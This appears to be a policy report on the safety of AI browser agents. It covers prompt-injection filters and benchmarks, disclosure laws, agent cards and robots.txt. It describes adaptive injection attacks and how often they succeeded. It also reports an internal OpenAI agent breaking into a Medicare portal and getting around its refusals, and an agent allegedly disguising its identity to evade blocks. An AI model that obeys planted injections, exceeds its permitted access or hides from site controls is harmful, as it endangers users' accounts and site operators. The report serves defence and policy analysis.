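Perplexity's most substantial safety publication of 2025, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), describes a filter for detecting injections that sits between the browser and the agent's model. The developer first marks every tool that can return untrusted content, including pages, emails and calendar entries. A separate model then checks the raw text these tools return, because an AI-written summary might leave out the attack. The system splits long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if any piece looks malicious. The agent then receives a short notice that its last step was blocked, without details of the attack, so it can change course and inform the user.

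To train and test the filter, Zhang and colleagues built a set of 14,719 pages. They modelled the pages on anonymised data from a browser agent with millions of users, and inserted eleven types of attack. They also added harmless elements that resemble attacks, since real pages are full of hidden fields and commands such as "click here". On the 3,680 test pages, the filter caught 84.1% of attacks (its recall), and 97.8% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The usual combined score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

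F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.904

The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.863. It took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while the filter took under one second, a difference that matters for an agent that may open dozens of pages in a task. However, Zhang and colleagues note that most of the other models would match or beat the filter if trained on the same data.

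The filter missed about 16% of the test attacks. It did well on websites it had not seen in training, but its F1 score fell to 0.788 when attacks appeared in parts of a page where it had not seen them in training. It also reads only text, so it could not detect the image-based attacks that Brave had reported a month earlier.

Perplexity released the filter and the data openly, and others soon tested them. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that Comet already used BrowseSafe, and that researchers at the security firm Lasso got past the filter in 36% of attempts within hours, using standard techniques. Some of these attacks encoded the malicious text, according to TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026). Lasso's attacks differed from the paper's, so the 36% does not show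 that the paper's 16% is wrong. Neither figure is a failure rate for Comet, because an attack that passes the filter must still work on the agent's model, and Comet also asks users to confirm sensitive actions such as sending emails and placing orders, according to Evoke Security (2025). The BrowseSafe paper does not measure how often Comet asks when it should.

### What the developers have added since

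Both companies have published more on prompt injection since then, but mostly about models and filters. OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), cited in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), is about a browser that no longer exists. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) carried a notice that it was outdated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes newer prompt-injection results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks in chat rarely succeeded, while attacks through tools and outside content, the kind web agents mainly face, succeeded more often. But the card describes a model, and it is unclear which of the 2025 results still hold for the cloud browser that OpenAI now offers in ChatGPT Work.

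Perplexity's most informative new document is the paper *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. From about 1.09 million suspicious pages, they kept the 58,036 that a panel of three AI models judged to contain a real attempt to redirect an agent, known as an injection. Attackers were therefore already placing injections on live websites. The final benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections were taken word for word from live websites.

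They then ran seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. Each attack began with an injection from the benchmark. If it failed, other AI models studied what the agent had done, rewrote the injection and tried again, up to 64 times. Results for four of the seven models illustrate how much this changed:

| Model | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts | Of attacks that change data, succeeded within 64 |
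|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

A developer could correctly report either 0.49% or 65.23% for GPT-5.5. The lower figure estimates the risk from attacks already circulating on the web, and the higher one estimates the risk from an attacker who can study the agent and keep trying. The last column matters because some attacks only corrupt the agent's answer, for instance by making it tell the traveller that a train is full, while others make the agent change something, such as a booking.

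The results depend almost as much on how success is defined. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used another model to judge whether an agent had followed the injection. Sonnet 5 followed it on at least a fifth of the pages, although the original injections achieved the attacker's goal on only about 2% of tasks. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably exists because an agent can start to follow an instruction without achieving the attacker's goal.

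Readers need to know these test conditions for an attack rate to be useful, and Perplexity's paper reports them more fully than OpenAI's 2025 card does. But Chen and colleagues give rates only for other companies' models in a test environment, not for Comet with its own tools and safeguards. Perplexity competes with some of those companies, which is another reason for independent replication.

### Why a model's card cannot stand in for the agent's

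The most direct evidence comes from tests of how an agent's software passes a page to the model. The software may send the page's code, simplified text, a list of page elements or a screenshot. Chen and colleagues gave models the same pages in different forms, checking that each form contained the injection. Models caught fewer attacks when given simplified text, with a drop of about 14 to 16 percentage points for three types of attack. The agent's developer chooses the form, so the model's card can't account for it.

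A high detection score may not mean that the agent resists attacks either. In 74% of the cases where models followed an injection during a task, they had flagged the same page as an attack in a separate test. This also limits what the original BrowseSafe results can show about Comet, because a filter that recognises an attack protects the user only if the agent's software then stops the attack from reaching the model or taking effect.

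An agent's permissions determine how much damage a failure can do. In browsers, the same-origin policy normally prevents one site from reading a user's data on another. An agent can bypass this protection without exploiting a software bug, because it can follow an instruction it reads on a forum and open the user's email in another tab with the user's login. Comet can reach any account where the user is logged in, while ChatGPT Agent's hosted browser has only the logins and connections the user has given it. If the same model failed equally often in both, Comet's user might well lose more. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking.

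Memory adds a further risk, since an instruction stored in the agent's context might affect later tasks. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) reports that simple defences made two web agents reject most basic injections, but it treats attacks on memory as a more sophisticated threat that these defences don't resolve. OpenAI avoided part of this risk by disabling memory at launch, though the card says the company might revisit this decision. A reader in late 2026 would need a current document to know whether memory is still disabled.

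An agent can also be safer than its model. A model that fails a third of the hardest data-theft tests may do little harm if it has no access to private data, or if the software makes it ask the user before sending anything. A model card may therefore overstate or understate the agent's risk.

### Reasons for publishing less

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some information private, the most serious being that it could help attackers. The BrowseSafe filter hides the details of blocked attacks from the agent's replies partly so that attackers can't use them to improve. Releasing the filter also created a risk, because anyone can now test attacks against a copy until one gets through. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of real injections could be misused. But attackers can't learn how to carry out an attack from a failure rate alone. They can also buy a subscription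 and test the product, while most users and site operators have neither the time nor the skill to do so, so withholding the rates keeps more from the public than from a determined attacker. A developer can publish the rate and the test conditions immediately, and hold back the working attacks until it has fixed the weaknesses they exploit.

Competition is a less defensible reason for developers not to publish safety results, but probably a strong one. A company that admits to failing 33% of a difficult test can look worse than one that publishes nothing, even if the second company's product is weaker. Private tests add to the problem, and Zhang and colleagues complain that the benchmarks behind many system cards are unavailable to others, so nobody can compare the results. A shared public test would reduce the disadvantage of publishing, although developers might then train their agents to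 pass it. Perplexity's benchmarks could be a starting point if someone other than Perplexity runs the comparison.

Test results go out of date quickly. Perplexity changed Comet within two days of Brave's first report, and OpenAI can update its monitors whenever it learns of a new attack. This is a good argument against publishing a long report for every release, but a weaker one against a short, dated record of which version the developer tested, what has changed since, and which known flaws remain. Such a record would have shown Comet's users in August 2025 that the first fix had not worked.

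Some builders don't control the model inside their agent and can't report how it was trained, but Perplexity's work shows how much they can still do. Perplexity trained a filter from another company's open model, tested other developers' models with it, and hired an outside firm to attack the finished browser. A builder also decides which tools the agent has and when it must ask the user, and can measure how often the agent asks. Where customers set the permissions, as on many enterprise platforms, the builder can test the default settings and the most permissive ones.

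Users and site operators need different parts of this information. A traveller needs to know which accounts the agent can reach, which actions require approval and how often the agent fails to ask for it. The railway needs to know whether the agent reads hidden text or customer reviews, where an attacker could plant an instruction. It also needs to know whom to contact when a session looks compromised and how the agent handles logins. Amazon (2025) complained to Perplexity that Comet was logging in to customers' accounts without informing Amazon. OpenAI's card covers most of the traveller's questions for July 2025 but few of the railway's. Perplexity could answer many of them by publishing the same measurements for Comet that it has already published for other companies' models.

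## Laws and templates for publishing safety information

Perplexity probably has no legal duty to publish those measurements. The main AI disclosure laws in the European Union, California and New York apply mostly to companies that train large models, but much of an agent's risk depends on choices that another company may make later. For example, a start-up with ten employees might sell a browser agent for booking trains. It rents its model from a large developer, but it writes the software that operates the browser, chooses the agent's tools and decides when the agent must ask the traveller for approval. The start-up therefore has most of the information that the Index's researchers looked for and often could not find, but these laws require it to publish almost none of it.

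### What each law requires

| Law | Who is covered | What people outside can see | What goes only to authorities or business customers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | providers of AI systems that deal directly with people | a notice that the person is dealing with an AI | – | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | providers of general-purpose models | a summary of the training content | technical documentation; serious incidents, for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
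| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | mainly providers of systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | an entry in an EU database | instructions, accuracy figures, technical documentation | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California, SB 53 | developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | a safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | risk assessments of internal use; critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
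| New York, RAISE Act | large developers of frontier models | a safety framework | safety incidents, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 50 is the only one of these rules that clearly covers the booking agent. It requires the start-up to design the agent so that people who deal with it directly learn that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The traveller already knows, but if the agent writes to the railway's customer service about a refund, the employee who answers may not. The start-up should therefore make the agent disclose that it is an AI. This could change current practice, since most agents in the Index had no documented default on such disclosure. Article 50 does not require the agent to identify itself when it opens a page, because the railway's server is not a person. It doesn't require any safety information either.

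The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and serve many products, fall on the company that supplies the model. That company must publish a summary of its training content and keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office. It must also tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. The start-up receives this information but has no duty to pass it on or to add anything about its own software. According to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a business that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a model to a browser involves no training, so it does not make a business a provider.

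Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, must also test for that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to do this and helps providers show compliance. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so even providers' own tests may stay largely private.

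The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not booking trains. If the start-up sold the same agent for screening, it would face the more demanding high-risk duties and have to document the whole system, including accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Most of this documentation would go to employers and regulators, not to the public or the sites the agent visits. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to the dates in the table.

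California's law has a narrower scope. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the public sees a framework and a report before each new frontier model, while risk assessments and incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The start-up has not trained a frontier model, so it has no duties under the law, however many travellers use its agent.

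The traveller would also learn little about the agent from the public report. Its risk summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from a malicious page that tricks the agent into revealing a traveller's card details falls far below that threshold. The law also lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, although they must describe what they removed and why.

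SB 53 also leaves a gap for large developers, who must publish a new report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but not when they release a new product built on an existing one. If OpenAI gave an existing model a browser, a password manager and permission to make payments, it could create a much riskier system without having to publish another report. The system card for ChatGPT Agent was therefore more useful to a buyer than anything SB 53 would necessarily have required. New York's RAISE Act, amended after its passage to resemble California's law, also covers only developers of frontier models.

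A law could close this gap by placing the duty to publish on the company that chooses an agent's tools and default permissions. The main objection is cost. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53 as a retreat from an earlier, vetoed bill that would have required kill switches and extensive testing, and SB 53's focus on large developers spares smaller ones. A ten-person company can't produce a report as long as OpenAI's, but a law could require a few pages on the accounts the agent can reach, the actions that need approval and the tests the company has run, all of which it needs to know to build the product.

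### The Medicare portal: an incident without a deadline

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the government that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

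OpenAI had not released the agent as a product. The *Terms of Reference* that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published for a review of the incident describes a "non-public OpenAI model" on an internet research task. Information Age calls it an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, so it probably happened during one of them. The Index covers only agents that the public can use, so it would have excluded this one. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could not have learned about the agent from a product's system card.

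Official accounts of the agent's other activity are harder to reconcile. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had called its contact with three other government sites "entirely normal", with access only to public information. One was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site. According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Both accounts could be right about what the agent obtained, but a failed attempt to reach non-public data is hardly normal use of a website. Site operators would need to hear about such attempts too, and an incident rule limited to successful breaches would not cover them.

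OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the government about a "security vulnerability" another 29 days later, on 10 September, using an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before that email. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident only nine days after it was sent. A deadline for OpenAI would have shortened the 29-day delay, the longest that anyone could control, but the government also needed a better way to receive the report.

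No rule appears to have set such a deadline. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report from November, notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents of this kind. Nor would the laws in California, New York and Europe clearly have filled the gap:

- SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovery, which would have expired by 27 August at the latest. But apart from catastrophic harm, its "critical safety incidents" are limited to cases such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The portal breach probably meets none of these definitions, and a report would have gone to California.
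- The RAISE Act's 72 hours did not yet apply.
- The European code gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The underlying duty concerns models on the EU market, so it is doubtful that it covers a non-public model that entered a server in Australia.

None of the three would have required OpenAI to inform Services Australia itself, which was the only party able to repair the portal.

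Australia now plans its own reporting rule. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 10 November that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of the review, including mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", as quoted in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. However, the recommendation itself only tells the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it creates no duty and sets no start date.

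The companies do not oppose such a duty. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training when a model uses the internet in ways it should not. The inquiry's committee wanted to go further and place independent experts inside the leading AI companies. These experts might help companies discover incidents sooner. A reporting deadline cannot do that because it normally runs from the moment of discovery, and in this case discovery took longer than notification.

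The plans still do not settle who would report an incident caused by the start-up's booking agent. The start-up has the logs of what the agent did in the browser, while the model's supplier may see only the text sent through its service. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's reporting, lists six duties under consideration for "AI companies", including rapid reporting and publication of a safety framework. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a proposed criminal offence of failing to prevent harm would apply more specifically to the company responsible for developing the model. That fits OpenAI's case, where one company controlled everything, but for the booking agent it could make the supplier answerable for permissions that the start-up had chosen.

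The legality of the breach remains untested. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked about it. Companies will want to know their legal risk when deciding whether to report the next incident, and Head Topics expects the new rules to offer some protection from penalties to those that report in time. That seems sensible, because outsiders may never discover a breach recorded only in the developer's logs.

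### An agent card the start-up could publish now

The start-up could write a short agent-specific card without waiting for a law, using the eight safety fields of the Index as headings.

| Safety field | What the card for the booking agent would state |
|---|---|
| Guardrails | which actions need the traveller's approval, and how often the agent asked for it in tests |
| Sandboxing | where the browser runs, and which logins, files and memories the agent can reach |
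| Risk evaluation | the failures considered, such as wrong bookings, stolen card details and instructions hidden in pages |
| Internal safety evaluations | the version tested, the tools switched on, the number of attacks and attempts, and how many succeeded |
| Third-party testing | who tested what, when and for how long, and which flaws remain; or that nobody has |
| Benchmarks | scores for the agent, kept apart from the supplier's scores for the model |
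| Bug bounty | where to report a flaw, what the company pays, and whether it promises not to sue researchers acting in good faith |
| Known incidents | what happened, who was affected and what changed; or "none known", with a date |

The start-up could fill in most of these fields from documents it already has. The tests take more work, and their results need careful interpretation. Suppose the team runs 100 independent attacks on the agent and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no success would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. With roughly 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only success rates above 3%, and only for attacks like those in the test. Readers can work this out if the card gives "0 of 100" and describes the attacks, but not if it just describes the agent as "resistant to prompt injection".

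A card also needs a date and a rule for updates. Old test results can become misleading when the supplier replaces the model or the start-up adds a tool, even if nothing else changes. The start-up could repeat a small set of tests after each change and mark any results older than the current version. The card can omit working attacks, since publishing them could help an attacker.

The railway needs a different document, a web-conduct policy that sets out how the agent behaves towards sites. It would cover:

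- how the agent identifies itself, and how a site can verify this;
- whether it follows robots.txt when it opens a page for a user, as distinct from any crawler the company runs;
- what it does when it meets a CAPTCHA, a login page or a refusal;
- how many requests it may send per minute;
- whom a site operator can contact, and how quickly someone will reply.

The Medicare case shows why the third item matters. In Albanese's account, the portal repeatedly refused the agent, which then found a way around the refusals. A clear policy would state that the agent stops and tells its user when a site denies access. Site operators could check several of these promises, though not a claim about sandboxing, against their own logs. To do so, they need to know which visits came from the agent, so a policy that leaves out identification is hard to enforce.

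Outside testing is the most expensive item for a small company, and also the one on which the company's own claims are least credible. The start-up could commission a short test of its riskiest functions, such as payment and access to email, and publish the scope with the results. Several start-ups that use the same browser software could share the cost of testing the common parts. The tester would still have a conflict of interest because the companies pay for the work. Publishing a method that others can repeat limits that problem better than relying on the tester's name alone.

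Publishing a card also carries a legal risk. US law prohibits deceptive commercial claims, so the start-up's lawyers may prefer vague wording to a figure that turns out to be wrong. Large buyers could offset this by requiring a card before they sign a contract. Model suppliers could also require one in their terms of service, which would be quicker than legislation, but suppliers would then be asking customers to do something they do not always do for their own agents.

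### What voluntary disclosure has produced so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running source of evidence on whether AI companies keep publishing when no law requires it. Researchers check each company's public information against 100 indicators, on topics from training data to usage policies, and award one point for each indicator it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the three editions.

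| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | public material that the researchers collected | original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | reports that the companies submitted | original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six | revised 100 | 40.69 | 95 |

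The method changed both times, so the rise and fall in the averages may not mean that companies became more open and then less so. In 2024 the researchers asked companies for reports and counted information that appeared there for the first time. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise. The two scores are therefore hard to compare as measures of what companies did unprompted. The new details did become public, however, which shows that a direct request from outside can lead companies to publish information.

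The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote many indicators to ask for more specific information, and they added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the industry changed. The added companies can't explain why those already in the Index lost points: Amazon lost two, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The rewritten indicators may explain part of these losses, and so may missing reports, since Anthropic and Mistral were among the six companies for which the researchers had to search for information themselves.

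Some of the decline is real, though, and not the result of changes in scoring. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues found similar reversals at other companies, so customers cannot rely on a company that voluntarily discloses information one year to disclose the same information about its next model.

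For the start-up, the spread between companies' scores matters more than the average. IBM scored 95 in 2025, which suggests that a company can disclose extensively despite commercial pressure. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If they are right, a public ranking can get companies out of the lowest ranks, but further improvement would require pressure from customers or the law.

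A company that scores high on model transparency may still publish little useful information about its agents. The Transparency Index's 2025 indicators mainly concern models and the companies behind them, although one covers the agent protocols a model supports and another covers how sites can opt out of a developer's crawler. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers disclosed considerably more than others, but in the AI Agent Index, enterprise platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields. IBM has the highest score in the Transparency Index's history, yet the AI Agent Index found no documented way to stop its watsonx agents. IBM answered detailed questions about its model, so it might well answer similar questions about its agents if researchers, customers or regulators asked them every year.

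## Robots.txt: an old rule for crawlers applied to agents

Robots.txt is a file that lists the pages a site's owner asks automated visitors not to fetch. It is the closest thing the web has to an established standard on permission for automated access, but it dates from a time when almost all automated visitors were crawlers. Developers now disagree about whether it applies when an agent opens a page at a user's request. The IETF group working on an update has not settled the question.

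### From 1994 to RFC 9309

Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to *The case for the robots exclusion protocol*, a contribution to an IETF workshop. Search engines adopted it, and it worked for decades without a formal standard. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) describes it as a voluntary arrangement based on "a clear signal and good manners", which nobody designed as a security tool or a legal framework.

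The formal standard came in September 2022 with RFC 9309, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Three of its four authors worked at Google. A file for the railway in the earlier examples could look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/
Allow: /search/help

User-agent: ExampleTrainer
Disallow: /

User-agent: ExampleAgent
Disallow: /booking/
```

Each group starts with one or more names, followed by the rules for the crawlers with those names. The asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own. If two rules fit the same page, the longer one applies, so crawlers in the asterisk group may open `/search/help` but nothing else under `/search/`. ExampleTrainer may not open any pages. ExampleAgent may open the search pages because it has its own group and can ignore the first one. An operator who adds a group for one visitor must repeat any general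 rules that should still apply to it.

Under RFC 9309, a crawler may visit everything on a site if the server answers that there is no robots.txt. If the server fails to answer properly, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits. A crawler may keep a copy of the file but should normally not use it for more than 24 hours.

The word "must" in these rules defines what a program has to do to conform to the standard. It gives the site no power over a program that ignores them. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they recommend security measures, such as a password, for pages that need protection. Listing a private page in robots.txt can make it easier to find, because anyone can read the file.

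### Three visitors to the same page

Suppose a search crawler, a traveller's browser and a web agent are each about to request the railway's page of Friday trains to Paris, which is under `/search/`.

| Visitor | Reads robots.txt? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search crawler without its own group | yes | skips the page, because the asterisk group disallows it |
| Traveller's browser | no | opens the page |
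| ExampleAgent, if its developer follows the file | yes | opens the page, but stays out of `/booking/` |
| Agent whose developer does not apply the file | no | opens any page the server will deliver |

A site operator can't write robots.txt rules for a specific agent if that agent has no published name. The agent could still follow the rules under `User-agent: *`, which apply to any crawler the file doesn't name, but then it would have to skip disallowed pages that its user can open by hand.

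Whether the standard covers web agents depends on how one reads its definition of a crawler. Koster and colleagues define crawlers as "automated clients", which includes an agent that clicks through a booking. But their example is a search engine that follows links from page to page, and the problem they describe is crawlers visiting a whole site. An agent that opens six pages to buy one ticket doesn't cause that problem. The text does not mention user-triggered requests, so it can support either a literal reading that includes web agents or a narrower one, based on its stated purpose, that mainly covers bulk collection.

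### Is an agent's visit the user's visit?

In *Agents or Bots?*, a post from August 2025, Perplexity argued that a rule for programs that collect pages in bulk should not apply to its assistant. The company said the assistant fetches a page when a user's question requires it, uses the page to answer and does not store it for training, as a human assistant would.

Site operators object that a request puts the same load on their servers whoever started it. This is true of a single request but less true of the total load. A crawler may fetch every page whether or not anyone wants to read it, while the number of user-triggered requests depends on demand. But an agent can open far more pages to answer one question than a person would.

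Their objection about lost visitors is stronger, at least for some sites. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants cited data that fetching pages for AI answers was replacing traditional search traffic and sending fewer readers to small publishers. They also worried that garbled answers, such as recipes assembled from several sources or incorrect itineraries, could damage publishers' reputations. A recipe site that relies on advertising loses income when a summary replaces the visit, while the railway still sells a ticket but loses the chance to show the traveller an upgrade or a hotel offer.

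Operators also lose control over how their pages reach the reader, though they never had much of that control over browsers. People use ad blockers, translation tools and screen readers, none of which robots.txt governs. At the same meeting, one participant argued that controlling what people do with information after publication conflicts with the bargain behind the open web. Minutes published by the IETF (2026) show that the chairs had raised a related concern in March about assistive technology for disabled people. A rule covering all software that acts for a user could affect these tools too.

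The comparison with a human assistant is convincing when a user names a page and the agent reads it. It is weaker when one question sets off hundreds of requests, since no human assistant works at that scale. A standard could treat an agent as a visitor up to a certain number of pages and as a crawler beyond that. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but a site could check it in its own logs, whereas it can't check whether a user asked for a page.

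### What the developers promise

Four large developers treat the same kind of request differently. The table uses their documentation from around the end of 2025, except for Anthropic's controls, which Search Engine Journal checked on 30 October 2026 for its article *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*.

| Developer | Name in user-triggered requests | Policy on robots.txt |
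|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | rules may not apply, because a user started the request |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | follows the rules, so a site can exclude it |
| Google | several user-triggered fetchers | generally ignore the rules |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | generally ignores the rules |

OpenAI adopted the wording "may not apply" in December 2025. It is less informative than Google's or Perplexity's policy because a site operator can't tell from it when the rules apply. All four developers accept robots.txt for the crawlers that build their search indexes or collect training text, so they disagree only about requests made for a user.

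Anthropic's policy gives site operators the most control, but it is less convenient for users. Many operators wrote their asterisk groups years ago to keep search crawlers away from pages of little use in an index, such as search results. An agent that follows those rules won't open these pages, even though the operator might be happy for a customer to see them. The user may then switch to a competing agent that opens them, which gives developers a commercial reason not to follow the file.

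These policies also leave out much of what web agents do, because they cover only requests that carry the listed bot names, usually from the developer's own servers. A rule for Claude-User probably has no effect on the Claude for Chrome extension, which sends its requests through the user's browser. A web-conduct policy could close part of this gap by stating which robots.txt group each product follows, not just each named bot.

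### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of hiding its crawling from sites that had tried to block it. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked them by name.

Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody had linked to. It put a robots.txt file on each that disallowed all automated visitors, and added rules to block Perplexity's declared bots. It then asked Perplexity about these domains and received detailed answers about their content. According to Cloudflare, when the declared bots were blocked, other requests arrived with a User-Agent string that imitated Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and changed networks to avoid blocks. Once Cloudflare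 blocked them too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer.

For comparison, Cloudflare ran the same test with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, found that the file disallowed it, and stopped. No disguised requests followed. The result is from August 2025, before OpenAI changed its documentation, so it may no longer hold.

Cloudflare also estimated that, across its network, Perplexity's declared user-triggered bot made 20 to 25 million requests a day and the undeclared one made another 3 to 6 million. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic for its customers.

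Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers to many customers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, and dismissed the report as publicity. Cloudflare does have a commercial interest, since it offers bot protection and had introduced a service a month earlier that lets sites charge AI crawlers for access.

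Perplexity's reply seriously challenges Cloudflare's traffic estimate. If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare overstated the undeclared traffic by a factor of at least 65. The reply is a much weaker answer to the test on the new domains, because Perplexity's product answered questions about pages that hardly anyone else could have known about. An outside company may have fetched those pages, but Perplexity would still have been using that company to get past a block.

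Cloudflare's test shows less about robots.txt than the headlines suggested. Its staff asked about specific domains, so the requests were user-triggered, and Perplexity openly states that it generally ignores robots.txt for those. The more serious finding is that the agent hid its identity after being refused, which Perplexity's argument about acting for users does not justify. An independent team could repeat the experiment cheaply with only a few new domains and access to their logs.

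### How often bots comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, ran a controlled study of compliance by changing the robots.txt rules on their own institution's websites and using 40 days of anonymised server logs to see how visitors responded. The logs contained 130 bots that identified themselves and many that did not. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

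Changing the rules helps show whether bots follow them. In ordinary logs, a bot that stays away from a disallowed page may have had no interest in it. If it visits under a lenient rule and stops under a strict one, the rule probably made the difference. The timing is harder to interpret because a compliant bot may use a stored copy of the old rules for up to 24 hours after a change. The study also covers only one institution, whose pages may attract different bots than a shop's or a newspaper's.

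TollBit's *State of the Bots* reports that in the last quarter of 2024, 3.3% of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites went to pages that robots.txt disallowed for them. By the second quarter of 2025, the share was 13.26%. Some of that rise may come from site operators adding new rules, since a bot that behaves as before will then violate more of them. TollBit also gains from evidence that robots.txt alone does not work, because it helps publishers charge AI bots.

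TollBit's 13.26% figure includes bots that fetch pages for users. If Perplexity-User opens a disallowed page, it ignores the site's robots.txt, but Perplexity is still acting as its own documentation describes. The figure is therefore not the share of requests in which developers broke a promise. Both sources also rely mainly on bots that identify themselves, which are presumably more likely to comply than bots that hide.

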